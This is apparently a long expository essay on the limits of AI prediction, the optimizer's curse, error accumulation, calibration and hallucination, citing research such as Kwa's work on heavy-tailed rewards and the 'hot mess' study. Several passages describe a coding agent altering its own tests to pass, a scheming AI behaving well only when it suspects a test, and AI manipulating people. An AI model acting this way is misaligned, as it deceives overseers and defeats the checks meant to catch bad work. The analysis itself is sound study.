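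The most direct test would compare forecasts with the true probabilities, but these can't be measured for an event that happens only once, such as an election. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute is avoiding this problem by using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. Researchers can save a game, replay it many times from the same point and count how often each outcome occurs. The institute wants to test predictions about causes, but the same method could show how far forecasters are from the best possible score. Real politics is harder to forecast than a computer game, so a small gap in Freeciv would not guarantee a small one elsewhere.

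### Where forecasters still have room to improve

Most tournament questions are about whether something will happen, but someone choosing a policy needs to know what will happen if they choose it. Alexander reports that when the institute tested AI models on such conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to think AI has improved since then but is still behind the best superforecasters.

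Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a decision-maker, because it doesn't show whether the condition causes the outcome. For example, if a weak US economy leads voters to elect Democrats, the economy may still be weak after the election, even though electing Democrats didn't cause that. A forecaster could separate correlation from causation by estimating what would happen in every combination of relevant circumstances. Ten yes-or-no circumstances have 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for most human teams but easy for an AI. At least one company already tries something similar, though no study has shown how well it works. If it works, AI could get ahead of people by answering questions they rarely have time to attempt, even if it never beats them at ordinary ones.

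Forecasts of AI progress also seem to leave room for improvement. According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems with million-dollar prizes, by the end of the year. OpenAI solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September. A mathematician used Claude to find a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, and Lean's maintainers certified the proof in November.

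One such miss proves little, since events with a 5% probability should happen one time in 20. But a forecaster who is wrong in the same direction every year could improve by moving every forecast the other way. On this subject, the forecasters therefore lacked what Yudkowsky calls epistemic efficiency, because an observer could have predicted the direction of their errors. (Some of the experts Alexander consulted doubt that forecasting AI is a special problem at all.)

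The evidence gives Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction some support for short-term questions about the news, but it gives much less support to the idea that people are near the limit at forecasting in general.

### How predictable does a victim have to be?

Narayanan and Kapoor's other prediction is about persuading people to act against their own interests, which is much harder to test than forecasting. They discuss *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, a study in which AI models tried to influence people in conversation. Some tests measured only whether a person believed a claim afterwards, which required no sacrifice. In others, the model tried to persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity, something many do willingly. Neither kind shows whether an AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous, as the paper partly acknowledges.

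Heninger and Johnson argue that manipulation is harder if nobody can predict how a person will respond. AI Impacts reports that chaos in neurons typically magnifies small errors in less than a second. Where a person's behaviour depends on those neurons, even the best possible copy of their brain would soon stop behaving like the original. That would make it harder for a superintelligence to manipulate someone by testing thousands of messages on a simulation of them and sending the one that worked best.

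This is a good argument against controlling someone by predicting their every thought, but ordinary manipulation requires much less prediction. A fraudster who messages a million people and convinces one in 10,000 gets 100 victims without predicting what any one of them will do. In a conversation, the manipulator can also adjust after each reply, just as an agent can measure a pinball's position again after every bounce. AI Impacts accepts that much human behaviour is predictable, at least statistically, and suggests using the most effective brainwashing people have achieved as a rough guide to the ceiling. However, a machine that could talk to millions of people at once might learn techniques that no human has had the chance to discover.

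### Does a low ceiling mean low danger?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will be much easier to control if it cannot do much more than people who use AI. Such a limit would remove some dangers. For example, an AI that can't foresee how its operators will react can't rely on a plan that requires a particular reaction. But an AI can be dangerous without being much better than people at predicting the world.

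Chaos limits people too, yet they have learned to fly aircraft through unpredictable air. Anyone arguing that a more intelligent agent would gain little would have to show that people have already found most of the useful regularities in the world. If people had, human science would be nearly finished, which few people believe.

An agent can often choose a plan that avoids the unpredictable parts of the world. AI Impacts mocks a story in which an AI's remark slightly changes the listener's tone of voice in a later conversation, setting off a chain of events that ends with nanofactories able to kill everyone. No intelligence could make the predictions this plan requires. A competent agent would choose a simpler plan, or observe the result of each step and adjust.

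An AI agent may also be able to control what it can't predict. Harford quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz as saying that the only sure way to know where someone will be tomorrow is to make them be there. An agent that runs a city's trains doesn't need to forecast where a passenger will get off if it can decide where the train stops.

In a conflict, an agent only has to be better than its opponents, not close to perfect, and a small advantage can be enough if they meet often. Suppose one side has a 52% chance of winning each of many independent, equally important contests. It has about an 89% chance of winning most of 1,000 contests, and is almost certain to win most of 10,000. In a single decisive contest, it would still have a 48% chance of losing.

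Speed and cost matter even when accuracy is equal. Alexander estimates that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, whereas an AI can answer at once. An organisation that can afford good forecasts for every decision has an advantage over one that can afford equally good forecasts for only ten decisions a year.

A commenter on the forum version of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* expects that AI will eventually be able to imitate ten trillion unusually smart and conscientious people, each running at 100 times human speed. They could not know everything, but they would still be far more capable than we are. The gain depends on the task, however. In Metaculus's summer contest, a combination of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the best ten. Many of the bots were weak, and including their forecasts in the average didn't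 help. Ten trillion workers could run many experiments at once, but they wouldn't necessarily produce a better forecast of the next election.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people will have AI too. They consider speed irrelevant to most tasks. Where it matters, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, they say people already build narrow automatic tools and keep control of the whole system. AI Impacts also argues that the ceilings are low, but it doubts that people with narrow AI could compete with a superintelligence. The disagreement therefore depends less on the ceiling than on whether the AI systems helping people are about as capable as the AI they face, and whether those systems actually serve people's interests.

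### When the mistakes are the danger

In 2025 the blogger juggins drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the limits on intelligence, arguing that a superintelligence could overpower people whenever it wanted to and might also destroy them by accident, for example while experimenting with advanced physics. A more capable agent can attempt more powerful things, so its mistakes can become more harmful even as they become rarer. An accident with a nuclear reactor can do far more damage than one with a chemistry set.

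The argument depends on the difference between knowing facts and knowing how to do something. A surgeon can learn from books where an artery is, but still needs practice. Surgeons can also learn from earlier surgeons' failures. An agent that attempts something radically new has no earlier failures to learn from, so it has to make some of the mistakes itself. If it understood this, it might become reluctant to act. People may also be unable to recognise its mistakes in time, because they don't understand what it is trying to do.

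Existing knowledge may contain much of what an agent needs. Engineers, for example, can rule out most bad bridge designs by calculation, without building them. A more capable agent might use what people already know to work out many skills that nobody has practised. It would then need fewer experiments than a human, and perhaps none for some tasks.

A stronger reply is that mistakes would almost disappear with enough intelligence. The agent would learn the rules that govern atoms, use them to simulate molecules, and work up through cells and people to the whole world. Because every atom of a given kind follows the same rules, it would have far fewer numbers to learn than if it studied each object separately. It could then make its mistakes in simulations, where they would do no harm. Even the commenter who proposed this made an exception for a still smarter superintelligence, since simulating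 one would amount to building it.

This reply is right that knowing the rules can prevent many mistakes, but a simulation also needs a starting state and enough computing power. Knowing every rule of fluid motion isn't enough to forecast a gust. That wouldn't matter for many experiments. For example, a simulation can show that a bridge will stand in any wind below a certain speed without predicting a single gust. The reply is weakest where a small unmeasured difference could turn a harmless result into a disaster.

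Sceptics of juggins's argument also point out that people make mistakes all the time and still dominate chimpanzees. Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contained an error, but errors like that don't help chimpanzees resist us. This is a good reason to doubt that fallibility would protect us from a hostile superintelligence. It is no reason to worry less about accidents, since people who meant chimpanzees no harm have cleared much of their forest.

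## What happens to small errors under strong optimisation and over long plans?

An agent whose estimates are nearly always close to the truth can still choose badly if it compares a great many plans, because the plan that looks best is often one it has overestimated. Small risks also add up when a plan has many steps. A more capable agent makes smaller errors, but it can also search through more plans and attempt longer ones.

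### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Suppose an agent is choosing among 100 plans that are all worth exactly zero, though it doesn't know this. The errors in its estimates of their value follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of them are smaller than 1. The agent picks the plan with the highest estimate, and on average that estimate is about 2.5 too high. With 10,000 plans, it is about 3.9 too high.

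Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name. The individual estimates need not be biased, because choosing the highest one favours plans whose errors happen to be positive. The effect is weaker when one plan is much better than the rest, since the agent would probably choose that plan despite the noise. (Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction replaced the paper's figures for such cases, which came from a faulty simulation, but this pattern remained.)

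When all the plans are equally good, the curse causes only disappointment. It does more harm when it makes the agent give up something better. If the agent also had a safe option that it knew was worth 1, it would almost always choose one of the 100 worthless plans instead.

### Halving every estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust the estimates with Bayesian methods, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". Suppose the plans' true values now vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the same as the errors. An agent that knows this should halve every estimate. The best-looking of 100 plans has an average estimate of about 3.5, and half of that, 1.8, is what such a plan is really worth on average. In general, the agent should multiply each estimate by

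$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+n^2},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the true values and $n$ that of the errors.

If the errors are equally large for every plan, this shrinkage changes what the agent expects but not which plan it prefers. If some plans are harder to judge than others, it can also change the choice. Suppose a familiar plan has an estimate of 2 and an error of 0.5, while a novel plan has an estimate of 3 and an error of 2. After shrinkage, the estimate is 1.6 for the familiar plan and 0.6 for the novel one.

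The correction fails if the agent is wrong about its own errors. An agent that thinks they have a standard deviation of 0.5, when it is really 1, will multiply its estimates by 0.8 instead of 0.5. It will expect 2.8 from the best-looking of 100 plans and get 1.8. With 10,000 plans it will expect 4.4 and get 2.7, so a wider search increases the shortfall. The agent could discover its mistake by comparing past expectations with results, but that record may be weak evidence about plans unlike any it has tried.

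### When a harder search makes things worse

Even the overconfident agent found a better plan by searching more widely, worth 2.7 instead of 1.8. This benefit depends on how the errors are distributed. Thomas Kwa and colleagues showed in 2024 how it can disappear when an agent optimises a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for what people really want.

The trouble comes from heavy-tailed errors, meaning that huge errors are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. Suppose the plans' true values still follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, but the chance of an error larger than $x$ falls only as $1/x^3$ when $x$ is large. A plan with a score of 10 is then worth about 0.4 on average, compared with 5 if the errors followed the same bell curve as the values. A plan with a score of 100 is worth about 0.04. Fewer than one plan in $10^{23}$ has a true value of 10 or more,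 so nearly every plan that scores 10 does so because of an error. Beyond a certain point, demanding a higher score lowers the average value of the chosen plan towards that of a plan picked at random.

Developers who train language models on a learned score usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour. Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty does not prevent training from exploiting errors in the score when those errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the original model has one chance in a trillion of producing an answer that scores at least 10,000 by mistake, and training raises this to one in 1,000 without changing the relative probabilities of the other answers. The average score rises by about 10 or more, although the answers are no better, and the KL divergence, the usual measure of how far the behaviour has moved, is less than 0.03 bits.

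How often this happens is an empirical question. Kwa and colleagues tested several of the learned scores that developers use in training and found no sign of heavy tails. But many quantities in the world do have heavy tails, and a score with an exploitable bug can behave similarly. For example, a coding agent that finds a way to alter its own tests can get full marks for a program that doesn't work. Limiting how hard an agent optimises can reduce the danger, but it also rules out some good plans.

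### A thousand steps, or endless revisions

Even an agent that always chooses the right plan may slip while carrying it out. If each step has a 0.1% chance of a fatal slip, the chance of completing 1,000 steps is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%.

The same arithmetic applies to an agent that repeatedly rewrites itself. If each revision has a 1% chance of permanently damaging its goals, the chance that they are intact after 500 revisions is about 0.7%. To have a 99% chance of keeping them intact through all 500, the agent would need to cut the risk to about 0.002% per revision.

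If the revisions never end, any constant risk makes eventual damage certain. Let $p_n$ be the chance of damage at revision $n$. When these chances are small and independent, the probability of surviving all the revisions is about

$$e^{-(p_1+p_2+p_3+\cdots)}.$$

The agent's chance of keeping its goals forever is above zero only if the risks from each revision add up to a finite sum. Suppose the risk starts at 1% and halves with each revision. The sum is then 2%, so the agent has about a 98% chance of keeping its goals forever. If the risk instead goes 1%, a half of 1%, a third of 1% and so on, the sum grows without limit and the goals are certain to be damaged eventually. But the agent still has an 87% chance of intact goals after a million revisions, and the chance doesn't drop below half until about $10^{30}$ revisions.

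So the theorem about endless revisions matters less in practice than the total risk over the revisions an agent will actually make. A more capable agent might make each revision more carefully than the last, but it might also make larger changes to a system that is harder to check.

### Repairing errors before they add up

The calculation also assumes that nobody can repair the damage. Suppose the agent keeps three copies of its goals, each with an independent 1% chance of damage at every revision, and afterwards restores any copy that disagrees with the other two. Damage lasts only if it hits at least two copies in the same revision, which has about a 0.03% chance of happening each time. The chance that the goals are intact after 500 revisions rises from 0.7% to 86%, and with five copies it rises to 99.5%.

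Redundancy works this well only when the failures are independent. If one revision in 1,000 damages all the copies in the same way, no number of copies can raise the chance above 61%. The agent must also still want the repair. An agent that used its current goals to decide whether to restore its old ones might refuse once its goals had changed.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues ran a small test of this kind of correction. They collected 320 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to each of a set of hard science questions and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, as theory predicts, while the bias stayed the same. They add that averaging is often impractical for an agent acting in the world, because it usually can't go back to the start and try again.

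### How quickly have errors per step fallen?

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that an AI agent might have a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. Its success rate would then have a half-life, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour ones.

The data come from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, mostly on software tasks with clear criteria for success. METR times skilled people on the tasks and calculates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take on tasks that the model has an even chance of completing. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, and the AI usually finishes them sooner than a person would. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since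 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was doubling about every 3.6 months by November 2026. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

In Ord's model, a horizon of one hour means a 1.2% chance of failure per minute of human work, and a horizon of 27 hours means about 0.04%. If a step is a minute of work, the second figure is already below the 0.1% in the example above. An agent with the longer horizon would complete 1,000 minutes of work about 65% of the time, but it would have a 99% success rate only on tasks of up to about 23 minutes.

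But a constant risk per minute doesn't fit the data very well. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of two hours and 17 minutes, which by Ord's rule implies an 80% success rate on tasks of 44 minutes. METR's figure, quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), was 25 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR usually gives a model six attempts at each task. If GPT-5 had failed through random slips at a constant rate, it would have succeeded on all six attempts for only a few per cent of these tasks. Much of its failure therefore came from tasks it couldn't do, and trying again would not fix that.

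A task's length is also an imperfect guide to its difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly changed between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in the human completion times. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The evidence for rapid improvement is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular error rate.

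AI makes errors much more often in real work than on these tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, extrapolated from benchmark scores, with data on how AI performs inside two companies. His ratios imply real 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. These figures may be too low, because some of the real tasks may be impossible for anyone. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard that Epoch AI, a research group, sets for its own employees on tasks from its daily work. METR itself says that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs and that AI agents do worse on messier ones.

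### Is a failing AI a hot mess?

Whether errors can be averaged away depends on how consistent they are. Hägele and colleagues measured this consistency using "error incoherence", the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias.

Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it doesn't measure how often the model is wrong. Suppose the right answer to a question is yes. A model that always answers no has an incoherence of zero, because all its error is bias. A model that answers no one time in ten is far better, but its incoherence is 90%, because its average Brier score of 0.1 is made up of 0.01 from squared bias and 0.09 from variance.

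In their main experiments, Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models of various sizes. They gave the models multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real software bugs to fix, and questions such as whether they would accept being switched off. The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question.

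Incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning, or the number of actions, in every setting. This could be partly because models reason for longer about harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared short and long attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were more incoherent. Telling a model to think for longer had a much weaker effect and usually reduced incoherence slightly.

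Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions but somewhat more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Making the networks larger reduced their bias faster than their variance. They seemed to learn where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

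Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended. They imagine an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down. They add that a model might still consistently pursue a bad goal that its developers trained into it by mistake.

### The critics and the reply

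Critics disputed that the measurements support this conclusion. One wrote that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost perfectly "incoherent" but could still be extremely good at achieving its goals. Another pointed out that good strategies are often random. An ideal player of matching pennies shows heads at random half the time, so a measure of how much its moves vary would rate it as incoherent.

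Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who proposed the hot mess theory in 2023 and co-wrote the study, replied that a model with mostly random errors would indeed be safer, because any bad goal it pursued would probably vary from day to day and between copies. This is reasonable for a model with inconsistent goals, but high variance in answers to exam questions is weak evidence that a model's goals vary, since it can answer chemistry questions inconsistently and still pursue the same goal every day.

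The critics also said that the study overstated its results on model size, since in most experiments larger models were as incoherent as smaller ones or less so. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the overall result depends on how one weighs the experiments, but that greater size at least did not reliably make errors more coherent. He apologised for sloppy passages in the blog post about the study, and the revised version describes the relationship between size and incoherence as inconsistent. He still defended using trends in current models to predict superintelligent ones, which he trusts more than thought experiments.

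The comparison of short and long attempts is also open to objection, because a long chain of reasoning may make more of the wrong answers look plausible than a short one does. The extra variety in errors would then come from the questions, and the experiment would show little about the models. The link between long reasoning and inconsistent errors is still the study's best-supported finding, but its cause is uncertain.

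The study is less informative about deliberate deception. Sohl-Dickstein argues that a scheming AI would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome its makers didn't want. But such an AI could behave well whenever it suspected a test, and its measured errors might then be few and random. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a known right answer and can't directly measure hidden goals.

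METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that failures on long tasks need not be mostly random. If we score each task only as passed or failed, the thirds METR reports imply that variance made up at most about a sixth of GPT-5's error on tasks of around two hours. Most of the rest came from tasks it failed every time. Failing every time is bias in the statistical sense, but those figures give no evidence of a wrong goal. A programmer who can't fix a particular bug will also fail every time, perhaps in a different way on each attempt.

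## Can an agent tell when it is likely to be wrong?

A programmer who knows that a bug is too hard for them can ask for help, which is usually better than shipping a broken program. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. Each mistake costs $100, and checking a decision costs $1 and corrects any mistake in it. If the agent gives no warnings, its mistakes cost $10,000. If it flags 150 decisions for checking, and these include 95 of the mistakes, the total falls to $650 ($150 for the checks and $500 for the five remaining mistakes), although the agent is no better at deciding.

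Such warnings are useful only if the agent is calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities.

### Calibration is not accuracy

*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) describes a place where it rains every second day. One forecaster says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one. Another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, because it rains on the stated share of days for each probability they give. But only the first distinguishes wet days from dry ones, so the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has 0.25.

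The Brier score is the sum of two parts. The calibration score is the average squared gap between each forecast and how often it rained after that forecast. The refinement score measures how much the weather varied among days with the same forecast. A third forecaster who says 75% before every wet day and 25% before every dry one is poorly calibrated, but separates the two kinds of day perfectly. Their Brier score is 0.0625, much better than that of the calibrated forecaster who always says 50%.

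Poor calibration is also the easier fault to repair. Anyone with a record of the third forecaster's results could replace each 75% with the share of earlier 75% days on which it rained. Foster and Hart prove that this correction removes the error due to poor calibration in the long run, whatever the weather. It can't improve the constant 50% forecast, because that forecast doesn't separate wet days from dry ones.

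### Why a Bayesian expects to be calibrated

A Bayesian agent starts with a prior and updates it by the rules of probability. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved that if such an agent learns each outcome before making its next forecast, it must be certain that it will be calibrated in the long run. For example, if it gives rain a 30% chance on each of many days, it must be certain that the share of those days with rain will approach 30% as the number of such days grows.

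*A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) explains that without feedback, an agent may know in advance that it will look miscalibrated. An agent is in this position if it gives 50% to each of a million statements that all depend on the same distant digit of π.

Dawid concludes from his theorem that a consistent forecaster must "completely discount the possibility that he might be miscalibrated", even when its record is poor. Suppose that each day an agent names a temperature it thinks the next day has a 50% chance of exceeding, and 80% of past days have exceeded the temperature named for them. That record is a clear reason to name higher temperatures, but the agent's latest forecast already takes it into account and still gives tomorrow a 50% chance. Dawid thought the agent should correct itself anyway, even though it would no longer be following its original prior,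 and should treat its own beliefs as provisionally as it would treat a statistical program.

The statistician Joseph Kadane replied that consistency was never meant to guarantee good forecasts. Someone who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day is consistent too. He also pointed out that no finite record strictly contradicts a claim about the long run. Neither point makes the agent's certainty better evidence, so a sensible agent would still check its record.

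### Calibration without knowledge

No prior is calibrated for every possible sequence of weather. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) shows how to construct, for any given prior, weather for which it is miscalibrated. When the forecast is 50% or less, the true chance of rain is 50 points higher, so it rains on 80% of the days with a 30% forecast. When the forecast is above 50%, the true chance is 100% minus the forecast. Dawid gave a simpler example the same year, in which it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Every forecast is then at least 50 points off, much as any program that tries to predict Legg's sequence fails.

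Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can avoid this by randomising. Suppose the possible forecasts are 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and the forecaster keeps a separate record for each. It can't have rained less often than forecast on the 0% days, or more often than forecast on the 100% days. So either some forecast has a record that is exactly right, and the forecaster can use it, or there are two neighbouring forecasts, say 40% and 50%, where it has rained more often than forecast after the lower one and less often than forecast after the higher one.

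The forecaster chooses at random between the 40% and 50% forecasts. Rain would improve the record for 50% and worsen the record for 40%, while a dry day would do the reverse. With suitable odds of choosing each forecast, the two effects nearly cancel, so on average the overall record hardly worsens whether or not it rains. Spacing the available forecasts more closely brings the forecaster closer to perfect calibration.

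Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, call this "backcasting" because the method balances past errors without predicting anything about tomorrow, so a forecaster who knows no meteorology can use it.

Other tests have the same weakness. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) describes a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni about tests that finish after a fixed number of days and almost always pass a forecaster who states the true probabilities. For any such test, an ignorant forecaster can use some random method to pass almost always too. But the method may require an unrealistic amount of computation. Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra designed a quick test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only if it could factor large numbers. Comparing forecasters also helps, especially if they don't know each other's methods.

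The guarantee requires that nobody who controls the outcome sees the random choice first. As *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) points out, someone who sees the forecast could make the event happen only when the forecast is below 50%. A weaker guarantee, which groups nearby forecasts together, holds even then. The forecaster can give forecasts just above and just below 50%, and the event then happens about half the time.

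Calibration is still useful to people who act on forecasts. A traveller in an unfamiliar city can decide to carry an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 70%, without studying the local forecaster's habits. Foster and Hart describe a large online retailer whose staff had learned to order more than its uncalibrated model predicted. When the retailer switched to a more accurate, calibrated model, it lost money until the staff stopped compensating. But an agent also needs refinement to flag its likely errors, because it has to separate the doubtful cases from the safe ones.

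### Growing surer of a wrong answer

An agent's confidence is least reliable when its model is misspecified. Suppose an agent watches the coin that lands heads 70% of the time, but considers only two possible rates, 50% and 80%, and starts equally confident in both. If 70% of the flips land heads, the agent's odds in favour of 80% change as follows.

| Flips | Heads | Odds in favour of 80% |
|---|---|---|
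| 10 | 7 | 1.7 to 1 |
| 100 | 70 | 224 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 700 | about $3\times10^{23}$ to 1 |

Both hypotheses are false, but the agent becomes practically certain of the 80% hypothesis. Its average log loss per flip is 0.04 bits higher than the truth's, while the 50% hypothesis's is 0.12 bits higher. This difference of 0.08 bits per flip accumulates. The agent's confidence reflects only how much better one hypothesis fits than the other, and more data of the same kind increases it.

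Checking the record would reveal this mistake, because the agent forecasts 80% and sees heads on 70% of flips, but it would not reveal every mistake. Dawid considers an agent that treats each day's weather as an independent flip of a coin with an unknown bias, when the weather comes in streaks. Suppose it rains on half of all days, but each day has a 90% chance of being like the day before. After 10,000 days, 5,000 of them wet, the agent is about 95% sure that the daily chance of rain is between 49% and 51%. Its forecast of 50% matches how often it rains, but its Brier score is 0.25, while a forecaster who gave each day a 90% chance of being like the day before would score 0.09.

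The agent would discover the streaks if it checked only the days that followed rain, but its model gives it no reason to do so. A few extra checks may not be enough. Foster and Vohra give the example of two dry days followed by two wet ones, repeated forever. A constant 50% forecast of rain is calibrated on the odd days and on the even days separately, although the weather is perfectly predictable. A more capable agent can try more checks and consider more hypotheses, but it can't be sure it has included the one that matters.

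### Why language models make things up

Language models sometimes confidently state plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

Kalai and Vempala (2023) showed in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large collection of text, can produce hallucinations even if every statement in the text is true. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the text are about people whose birthdays appear only once. By a statistical rule due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source would be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen. A model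 that imitates the source faithfully will make such statements equally often. It has to guess the dates, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong, so nearly all of these statements will be false.

The bound is close to the best possible, because Kalai and Vempala also describe a calibrated model that hallucinates at about this rate. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) found that the strength of each factor varies considerably between models and datasets, so they used the bound only as a qualitative guide.

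Kalai and colleagues extended the result to questions with prompts and to other kinds of error. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training source and half are random falsehoods. We count a statement as "judged true" if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible falsehoods. If the model misjudges a share $m$ of the statements, its error rate when it produces statements of its own is at least

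$$2m-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta,$$

where $|V|$ is the number of valid statements. The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often statements judged true appear in the model's output and how often they appear in the source. If $\delta$ is small and falsehoods far outnumber valid statements, a model that misjudges 10% of the test will produce errors at least about 20% of the time. Imitation training tends to make $\delta$ small, because otherwise raising or lowering the probabilities of all those statements together would make the imitation better.

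### How "I don't know" escapes the bound

A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. The bound allows this because $\delta$ is large when a model says "I don't know" far more often than its training text does. Such a model imitates the text poorly, but it is not overconfident about anything. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that hallucinations are inevitable only for models trained only to imitate text. A system with a database and a calculator could answer the questions they cover and decline all the others.

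Later training could teach models to decline in this way, but the usual tests discourage it. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, even a birthday guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The incentive remains when the model can search for information, because guessing still has a higher expected score when the search finds nothing.

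They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident, and taking away nine points for a wrong answer. With a confidence of $p$, the expected score for answering is then

$$p-9(1-p),$$

which is above zero only if $p$ is above 90%. For any other threshold $t$, the right penalty is $t/(1-t)$ points. The model also has to recognise its own uncertainty, but there is evidence that imitation training gives it some ability to do so. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after that stage, and became less so after further training with reinforcement learning.

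### How often leading models guess

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, measures how often models guess instead of admitting that they don't know a fact. It calculates the share of wrong answers, as opposed to partial answers or none, among the questions a model failed to answer correctly. In autumn 2026, the two lowest shares were 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and 11%, for its Gemini 4 Carbon.

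Knowing more facts does not necessarily make a model guess less. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in the version of the ranking that included the two Gemini models, with 68% of its answers correct. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 46, so it was wrong on about 22% of questions, or roughly two-thirds of those it failed to answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon's scores imply that it was right on about 59% and wrong on only about 5%. Claude Fable 5.1 therefore ranks above Gemini 4 Carbon on accuracy but below it on net score.

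All these models could have declined any question. Ignorance of a fact may be unavoidable for a model that can't look it up, but the differences between models suggest that most confident wrong answers of this kind result from developers' choices about training and grading. The low rates of wrong answers have a drawback, since Gemini 4 Carbon gave a partial answer or none on about 37% of questions, some of which it might have got right.

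Better incentives can't remove every confident error. The agent that is almost certain its coin lands heads 80% of the time would answer even if being wrong lost it a million points, because it sees no reason for doubt. An agent also can't always decline to answer, as it could in a quiz. If it is driving a car and is unsure whether to brake, it must still do something.

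## Which alignment strategies depend on near-perfect competence?

An agent that has to act while it is unsure will sometimes do harm, even if it means well. Some proposed strategies for alignment, the problem of building AI systems that do what people want, could tolerate an AI that makes mistakes about as often as people do. Others could end in disaster after one serious mistake.

Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants, whether or not it succeeds. An assistant who buys apples because he thinks his employer likes them is aligned in this sense, even if she prefers oranges. Learning her tastes would make him better at his job without making him more aligned. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano used the name "intent alignment" for this property. He accepts that an aligned AI could misunderstand instructions,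 miss a harmful side effect, or even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one.

Critics of this definition ask how to distinguish an AI that is wrong about what someone wants from one that is pursuing something else. An AI with a badly mistaken idea of its operator's wishes could do as much damage as one that ignored them. Christiano replies that avoiding such mistakes is a separate problem, which he considers less urgent and expects to need different methods.

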